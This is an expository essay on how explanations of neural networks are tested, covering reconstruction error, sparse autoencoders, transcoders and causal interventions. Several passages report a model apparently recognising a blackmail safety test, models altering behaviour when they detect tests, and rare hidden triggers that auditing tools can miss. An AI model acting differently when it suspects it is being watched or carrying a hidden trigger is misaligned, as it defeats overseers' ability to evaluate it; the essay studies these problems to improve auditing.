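# Reconstruction loss and causal faithfulness as tests of explanations of neural networks

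## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and two ways to test it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from data. Engineers choose its layout and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the method the network uses to translate a sentence or answer a question, so anyone who wants to know the method has to work it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this.

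Some explanations of neural networks are wrong. A wrong explanation can still be neat, readable and convincing, and researchers have not agreed on how to detect one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures among the main problems in interpretability research, along with the difficulty of distinguishing a model's real computation from an interpretation that people have imposed on it. Two kinds of test are widely used. One checks whether an explanation contains enough information to reconstruct the network's internal states or its outputs. The other changes an internal state and checks whether the network responds as the explanation predicts.

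### Layers, activations and features

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. The list computed at a given layer and position is called an activation. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, computes one activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each activation is a vector, usually with thousands of entries, and represents a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process as a learned algorithm in which different parts of the network carry out different steps.

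The individual entries are hard to interpret because a single neuron, which supplies one entry, tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually identify it with one such direction. The classic example comes from vectors for single words, where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". This suggests that one direction in the space represents gender.

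The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes out the simplest version, in which every concept has its own vector and the activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. The longer a concept's vector, the more strongly the concept is present. Because most concepts are absent from most texts, a network may also be able to represent more features than an activation has dimensions, an idea called superposition.

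The linear representation hypothesis is false if it means that every feature is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples. For instance, some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and some place numbers along a spiral. The weaker version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it was never meant to cover the counterexample.

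The result also depends on which feature the researcher looks for. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues discuss, researchers used simple linear classifiers to read the state of the board from a network trained on the game Othello. They first tried to tell black discs from white ones, and the classifiers were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when they tried to tell "my" discs from "yours" instead. The network did represent the discs linearly, but by player rather than by colour. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is definite enough to test only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

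### What counts as an explanation

Explanations of neural networks come in several forms. A dictionary of features is a long list of labelled directions, which lets a researcher describe an activation as a combination of a few labelled features. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. A person or another model then labels each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. A circuit describes the components or features that matter for one behaviour and the connections through which they affect each other.

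An explanation can also be an algorithm, a short program with named intermediate quantities. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, rather than the ordinary carrying that people might use. Roughly, the method turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

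The most recent kind of explanation is a passage of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models, one to explain an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text.

Sharkey and colleagues regard such descriptions as hypotheses. A researcher breaks the network into parts, proposes a role for each part and then has to check the proposal. If the check fails, either the proposed roles or the division into parts must change.

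### Three claims an explanation can make

A claim about the clock-arithmetic network can describe what a state contains ("this activation holds the first number"), what the model outputs ("the network gives the wrapped-around sum"), or the steps by which it produces the output ("the network turns both numbers into angles and adds them"). Explanations often mix these three kinds of claim, and evidence for one may give little support to another.

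To show what information a state contains, researchers commonly train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. If the probe is accurate on fresh examples, the information is very likely present, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents the word. Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it, and complain that the literature on linear representation often conflates the two.

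A claim about a network's outputs is easy to check on any given input by running the network, but the outputs reveal little about the method that produced them. Carrying digits and adding angles give the same answer to every sum, so no list of sums can tell them apart. Tests of language models reveal even less, because they cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard tests of whether one can keep track of another person's false belief. When another researcher changed the test items slightly without changing the required inference, language models did significantly worse. The original scores were therefore poor evidence that the model reasoned about beliefs as a child does.

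Claims about a model's internal steps are the most demanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its step-by-step account matches the model's internal mechanisms. A complete and correct account of the steps also determines the outputs, because following the steps produces them. But the steps can't be inferred from the outputs alone, as the two ways of doing clock arithmetic show.

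Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define an explanation as faithful if the intermediate states it gives closely match the model's own, layer by layer, over a stated range of data. This is stricter than matching outputs, but it still only compares states, and a state can match while the explanation is wrong about what the state does. Their other requirements partly address this problem. They want explanations to be causal, and they hold that an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and a researcher can cause the corresponding error by putting wrong information there.

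### Faithfulness and plausibility

Here, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the behaviour, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers were confusing the two, sometimes without saying which they had measured. The paper's simplest example is a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound right, but they need not reflect how the system reached its decision.

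Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Their second thought experiment shows that explanations can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights words that are presented as the reasons for its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon learn to trust the sensible-looking cases and distrust the others, and their own performance will improve even though every explanation is false.

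Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. That seems right for ordinary models, but perhaps a little too strong in general, because researchers who deliberately train a model to have a known flaw know part of the answer in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong on some inputs, and critics can nearly always find such an input. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which inputs.

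They do not settle how to measure it. One assumption they find behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Half of this is useful, because an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's must have missed something. The other half, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, fails because of the clock-arithmetic problem. Anyone who relies on it will accept a wrong account of the steps whenever the answers agree.

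### Correlation, causation and the two criteria

A claim about steps, unlike the other two, is causal. Ice cream sales and shark attacks rise and fall together, so each helps to predict the other, but closing the ice cream stands would not prevent any attacks. Millière and Buckner adopt a standard philosophical account on which one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. In a neural network, an intervention means setting part of the internal state to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read and alter any part of the network to arbitrary precision and repeat the experiment exactly, which biologists cannot do with a brain.

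Under the reconstruction criterion, a researcher derives an explanation from an activation, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, and scores the explanation by how closely the copy matches the original. (Some versions rebuild a layer's output or the model's final predictions.) The method does not require intervening on the computation under study. Much of its appeal is that it needs no human labels and runs automatically over enormous numbers of activations. A good score shows that the explanation carries enough information to recover the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this is all it shows, at least when the explanation is a text, because a sentence can pick out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark leads a librarian to the right book without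 describing its plot.

Under the intervention criterion, a researcher uses an explanation to predict how changing a particular state will change the output, then makes the change and checks the result. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier work on the model Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the proposed explanation is that it first arrives at "Texas". Researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had played no part in the computation, there would be no reason to expect that answer. The theory of causal abstraction extends this test from single cases to whole algorithms by requiring that matching changes to the network and the algorithm always have matching effects. Interventions are laborious, however, and they can still rely on an approximation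 of the model. The researchers measured the effect in the real model, but they took the Texas feature from a substitute network trained to imitate it, so part of the explanation still depended on the quality of the imitation.

The choice of criterion matters a great deal when good behaviour has more than one possible cause. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) relays the International AI Safety Report's finding that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail, and it never mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. But the text their method produced from the model's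 activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

An auditor needs to know whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. If it did, the result is weak evidence about what the model would do to a real engineer. The auditor cannot tell from the output, because the model declines either way. An accurate reconstruction of the activation is not enough either. The activation might reflect only that the prompt reads artificially, a possibility that Šekrst and Geld raise for findings of this kind. Even if the model did suspect a test, the suspicion might not have influenced its decision. To find out whether it did, the auditor would have to alter that part of the model's state and see whether the model still declines.

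## Reconstruction error and what a low value shows

Researchers apply the reconstruction criterion most often to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has two parts. The encoder reads an activation x and gives every direction in the dictionary a coefficient, which is zero for most of them. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b. The sum is the copy, written x̂:

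x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here the d's are the directions and the z's are their coefficients. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million directions on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

Training begins with random directions. The training procedure then feeds in activations from many millions of tokens and adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

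‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes coefficients towards zero. Neither term depends on what the network later does with the activation. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and use TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. In either case, researchers report the average number of nonzero coefficients per token, called L0.

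### Scoring the copy

A squared error of 50 means little until one knows how much the activations vary. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a very crude method, which is to guess the average activation x̄ every time. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

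A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than the average scores 0.

Two other scores require running the model. The researcher splices the copy into the network in place of the real activation and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. For a language model, the usual measure of performance is cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Loss recovered compares the spliced model with the original and with a model whose activation at that layer is set to zero. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the formula:

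loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, the spliced loss is 3.2 and the zeroed loss is 13.0. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. This figure is high largely because zeroing a whole layer's activation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does much better. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues point out that its spliced loss was no better than that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

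Loss also looks at only one token's probability at a time. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 each, and the text continues with "Paris". If the spliced model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.49 to "banana" and 0.01 to "Lyon", its loss is the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks up the difference, because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token t:

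KL = sum over t of p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

where p is the original model's distribution and q the spliced model's. In the "banana" case the KL divergence is about 2 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### What good scores establish

A high FVE limits how much the copy can leave out. If FVE is 0.9, the total error is a tenth of the total variance, so the copy can't completely miss any direction that carries more than a tenth of the variance. If L0 is also low, the activations must have some structure that lets a few directions describe each one.

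High loss recovered shows that the copy can replace the activation on average. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries. The model's loss was 3.139 nats, and replacing its activations with the output of a standard SAE with about 69 active directions per token raised the loss by 0.145 nats. Those 69 coefficients evidently preserve most of the information the model needs to predict ordinary text.

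These are real achievements, and an SAE with bad scores is not much use as an explanation. But a wrong explanation can still score well on either measure, because both are averages. FVE weights directions by their variance, and loss recovered weights tokens by how often they occur.

### A large direction that does nothing

In a hypothetical network, an activation has two independent parts, A and B. Part A has variance 99 and has no effect on later computation. Part B is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has variance 1, and it determines the probability that the network answers "yes". That probability is 0.99 when B is +1 and 0.01 when B is −1, and it would be 0.5 if B were 0. The network is perfectly calibrated, so "yes" is correct 99% of the time when B is +1 and 1% of the time when B is −1.

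A dictionary with only one direction has to drop A or B. If it drops B, the squared error is 1 out of 100 and FVE is 0.99, but the network's answers are no better than a coin toss. The network behaves exactly as before if the dictionary drops A instead, even though the error is 99 out of 100 and FVE is 0.01.

| The dictionary keeps | FVE | KL divergence from original output | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
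| A only | 0.99 | 0.64 nats | 0% |
| B only | 0.01 | 0 | 100% |

An SAE trained on squared error will keep A. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the general reason: squared error allocates the dictionary's capacity by distance in activation space and doesn't directly measure whether any particular quantity can still be predicted from the reconstruction.

Braun and colleagues found a milder case in GPT-2 small. They took the direction along which activations just before layer 10 (counting from zero) vary most. At every position except the first in a text, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with one from a different text. The model's output barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, lower than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance. The standard SAE still reproduced this direction faithfully, and 593 of its features fell in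 a cluster that pointed away from it. An SAE trained partly on the model's outputs had 2 features there. The direction does matter at the first position of a text, where its largest values occur, and the second SAE preserved those values.

### Errors of equal size

Distance is an unreliable guide to importance, because two errors of the same length can do different amounts of damage. In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small compared each SAE copy with a random point at the same distance from the real activation, over two million tokens. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the SAE copies changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on the output of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The write-up called the SAE errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall systematically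 on information that mattered for the model's predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison and got the same result, but argued that the comparison was unfair because real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while the random errors were spread evenly over all directions. So they built random errors from the difference between two activations, either real ones or simulated ones with the same pattern of variation. Compared with these, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. At layer 6 the two kinds of error did nearly the same damage, though at other layers they differed in ways that Lee and Heimersheim could not explain.

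The original finding is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appeared. It is still evidence against judging reconstructions by distance, because errors of the same length differed severalfold in their effects, depending on their direction.

SAE errors are also partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear formula. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its size. They suspect that the predictable part of the error contains features that the SAE has not yet learned. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

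A small change to training can undo part of the damage. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added KL divergence to the training objective for only the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run, and this closed 20–50% of the gap in loss. Other small corrections gave similar gains, but combining them added little, which suggests that they all fixed the same fault. This is roughly what one would expect if the SAE had found reasonable directions, but with slight errors that affected the model's output.

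### A behaviour on one token in 100,000

Measuring outputs would reveal the missing part B in the two-part activation, but it would miss a behaviour that is rare enough. Suppose a model behaves normally except after a trigger that affects 1 token in 100,000, and the dictionary has no direction for the trigger. On that token, the spliced model's loss rises by 10 nats, which means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 22,000. The mean loss over all tokens rises by only 10/100,000, or 0.0001 nats.

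With the losses used earlier, where 10 nats separated the original model from the zeroed one, missing the trigger lowers loss recovered from 98% to 97.999%. That is an added loss of 0.0001 nats. The ordinary errors of Braun and colleagues' standard SAE raised the loss by 0.145 nats, about 1,450 times as much, so nobody looking at the total would notice that the trigger was missing. Average KL divergence has the same weakness, since a divergence of 10 nats on one token adds only 0.0001 nats to the average over 100,000 tokens.

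Training does little to correct this. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calculates that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, the average correction to the feature's direction at each step is proportional to ρ. The same error therefore produces an average update a thousand times smaller for a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens than for one that appears once in 100.

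Korznikov and colleagues showed this effect with artificial data. They made activations with 100 entries by adding together a few features at a time from a known list of 3,200, with some features much more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%. The features they found were almost exclusively the most common ones.

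A similar gap appears in a large language model, this time for ordinary facts that rarely come up rather than secret triggers. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but O'Neill and colleagues recount that an SAE with 34 million directions had features for only about 60% of them.

### Perfect copies and rival dictionaries

Zero reconstruction error is easy to reach, so even a perfect score does not show that an explanation is good. A dictionary with a pair of opposite directions for each entry of the activation can copy every number exactly if there is no limit on how many directions it uses. This is the identity map, which explains nothing because it only returns the activation itself.

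Sparsity rules out that solution but not all similar ones. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary with infinitely many directions could reach zero error while using only one direction at a time, by having an entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be as sparse as possible but contain no structure.

Rival dictionaries exist in much less extreme conditions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves it for the simplest data imaginable, in which every activation is a multiple of one direction v. A version with numbers is easy to follow. Choose a direction u at right angles to v, and tilt v by 60 degrees towards u to get d₁ and by 60 degrees away from u to get d₂. The sideways parts cancel when the two are added, and each contributes half of v, so d₁ + d₂ = v. A dictionary holding d₁ and d₂ can therefore copy 3v exactly as 3d₁ + 3d₂, although v is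 not in it. (Negative multiples of v need the two opposite directions as well.)

The same construction with another direction u′, at right angles to both v and u, gives a second dictionary with zero error. The cosine similarity between its directions and those of the first has an absolute value of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical. Tilting the directions further from v brings the similarity arbitrarily close to zero. The proof covers TopK SAEs allowed at least two active directions, in activation spaces of at least three dimensions. A penalty on the size of the coefficients would favour v in this case, because the penalty for 3v is 3 with the dictionary that contains v and 6 with the others. TopK has no such penalty, so it does not favour the true direction.

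Penalties don't always remove the problem. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows, in a simplified model, that the objective can reward merging two features into one direction or splitting one feature across several, even with unlimited data. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that an SAE can have exactly the right directions and reconstruct every activation perfectly while still giving the wrong coefficients, which would misidentify the features present in a given text.

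SAEs do settle on such solutions in practice. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with 256 true features. Reconstruction error was close to zero in every run, but only 44 runs found any of the features, and none found all of them. The SAEs used 10 to 28 times as many directions per activation as the true description needed.

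Good reconstruction under tight sparsity can go along with finding the true features. Korznikov and colleagues found that when all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types of SAE recovered almost none. They think TopK's hard limit on active directions left less room for alternative solutions. But nobody has a list of the true features in a real network, so researchers can't tell from the score alone whether an SAE has found them.

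### Dictionaries that disagree

One way to check an SAE without a list of the features the network uses is to train it twice, from different random starting points (seeds), and compare the results. If the two dictionaries differ, at most one of them can be that list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports this comparison for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. With dictionaries of about 131,000 directions, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds.

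*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines when the agreement between seeds arises during training. Any two large dictionaries will contain some similar directions by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline from random dictionaries. With limited computing time, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between directions from different seeds was within 1.5% of that baseline. Longer training brought the directions closer together, but agreement about when each feature was active lagged behind.

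In a companion paper, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, reaching 0.73, compared with about 0.30 expected for random dictionaries.

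More data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was modestly worse than the reference SAE's, but only 2% of features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2026) recommends that researchers routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction.

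*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, another ICML paper, supports a more hopeful reading of the disagreement between seeds. It finds that the features which recur across seeds carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. The features that don't recur have weak individual effects and tend to lie in regions of activation space that do recur. Training with two seeds may therefore produce different axes for the same region. The paper recommends using stability across seeds as a filter for trustworthy features.

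That seems sensible for ordinary features, but it could backfire for safety. The unstable features respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, and their effects are "weak" on average. A feature for the one-in-100,000 trigger would fit that description well, so the filter might remove it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A stricter check is to run the whole method on a randomised network, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should routinely compare their findings with those from such a network. The paper is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time detected responses to human emotions.

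Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made that comparison for SAEs using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several randomised versions of each model, for instance by replacing the learned parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the activations of every version. Then they had a language model describe a sample of the features and tested whether the descriptions predicted where each feature was active.

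In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones on both reconstruction and description quality. The difference in description quality shrank as the models grew. An SAE can evidently produce sparse, describable features with a good FVE from a network that can't perform any task.

The SAEs may still have described those networks correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is itself sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and that a random network may preserve this sparsity. In support of this, they found that most features in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties. The standard scores did not measure this difference. Loss recovered is not useful here either, because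 a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. These baselines explained up to 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. The second version is less random than it sounds, since a direction could still change about a third of its make-up (36% of its squared length). Even so, a reader who saw only an FVE of 0.79 could not tell that training had done little to set the SAE's directions.

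### Training on the outputs

Defenders of SAEs can reasonably answer some of these objections by training on a better target than squared error. Braun and colleagues did this with what they call end-to-end SAEs. During training, they replace the frozen model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and minimise the KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the original ones, plus the usual sparsity penalty. The objective no longer includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer.

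This fixes the problem with the two-part activation. Dropping B now adds 0.64 nats to the loss and dropping A adds nothing, so the SAE will keep B. On GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs with the same number of active directions. They needed about 28 active directions per token to match the loss of a standard SAE that used 69.

Training SAEs on the model's output creates a new problem, because a copy can produce the right output through different computations from the original's. With end-to-end SAEs, the activations in later layers were much further from the original model's, and two random seeds gave quite different features. Braun and colleagues reduced both problems by adding a term that penalises errors in the later layers. Transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input, may also produce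 the right output through the wrong computations. Training on output also didn't reliably give better features. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation along an end-to-end feature had no more effect on the output than moving it along a standard one. Karvonen's retrained SAEs did better on some tests of their features, including causal ones, and worse on others.

Training on outputs changes almost nothing for the rare trigger, because the objective is still an average over tokens and a missing trigger still adds only 0.0001 nats to it. Changing how the losses are averaged would do more. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), their training objective gives extra weight to the worst errors by taking the exponential of each loss before averaging and the logarithm afterwards. With this objective,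 a missing trigger would add about 0.2 nats instead of 0.0001, assuming no other errors and the simplest setting of the weight.

That only helps if the trigger appears often enough in the training data, so the method also begins by collecting texts from the area of interest. O'Neill and colleagues similarly trained SAEs only on medical text, and these explained up to 20% more of the variance there than general-purpose SAEs did. Researchers studying how a model handles medicine know which texts to collect, but an auditor looking for a hidden trigger usually doesn't, because the trigger is still unknown.

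## Replacement models that match outputs by a different mechanism

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computes the next one. Researchers who want to describe that computation usually use a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input.

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. One such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

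Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced MLPs with wider, sparser ones, called transcoders, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Each transcoder feature has an input vector e, an output vector d and a constant c. For an MLP input x, the feature's activation is z = ReLU(e·x + c). The transcoder adds up the output vectors, weighted by these activations, just as an SAE adds up its directions. The training objective is again a squared error plus a sparsity penalty, but the error is now measured against the MLP's real output.

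Transcoders make it much easier to trace how one feature affects another. With SAEs before and after an MLP, the effect of an earlier feature on a later one passes through many neurons and changes with the rest of the input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same position is zᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ), and dᵢ·eⱼ is the same for every input. Transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret than SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined features without knowing their source, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

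But the change of target brings a new risk. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that a dictionary for a state may be awkward to use but won't mislead anyone about what the state contains, provided that its features are clear and account for the activations. A transcoder can have clear features and a low error and still compute its output by a different method from the MLP's, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. The two methods may then disagree on unfamiliar inputs. (Dunefsky and colleagues call the squared error the "faithfulness loss", but in the sense used here it only measures whether the outputs match.)

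### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Its features take their input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens explanations considerably. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen belongs to, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder placed all the Copenhagen features in layer 1.

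A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so trivial cases did not inflate the figure. This transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

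A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor stand-in for it, partly because errors compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the real output is (3, 1) and the prediction is (2, 1), the error term is (1, 0). They also fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the original model's values.

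The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. It would do so with any transcoder, even one with random features, because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. The weight of an arrow is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

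Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so an explanation can't trace influence back past them. On one representative prompt, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. With ordinary transcoders, the figures were 78% and 37%.

Error terms can make up far more of the graph on unusual prompts. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had set off the refusal. Fixing the attention patterns leaves out a different part of the mechanism. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to features marking B as correct, but did not show how the model had worked out that B was correct.

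### A transcoder that memorises

Error terms at least show where an explanation is incomplete. Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can have almost no error and be wrong anyway. The function to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which needs only two ReLU neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number in the training inputs is zero with a fixed probability and is otherwise drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly.

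Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data: p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The true function has no special treatment for p. But the correct solution uses three active features at p, one for each 1, and the training objective penalises active features. A single feature that detects the whole of p and outputs the whole of p is cheaper. The transcoder duly learned a feature of this form:

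p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Each time p appears, the shortcut uses two fewer active features, so it reduces the average sparsity penalty in proportion to how often p appears multiplied by the penalty's weight. This fits Olah's finding that this product controlled whether the memorising feature formed. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder had the memorising feature, and its ordinary features for the first three numbers had rotated so that they no longer responded to p.

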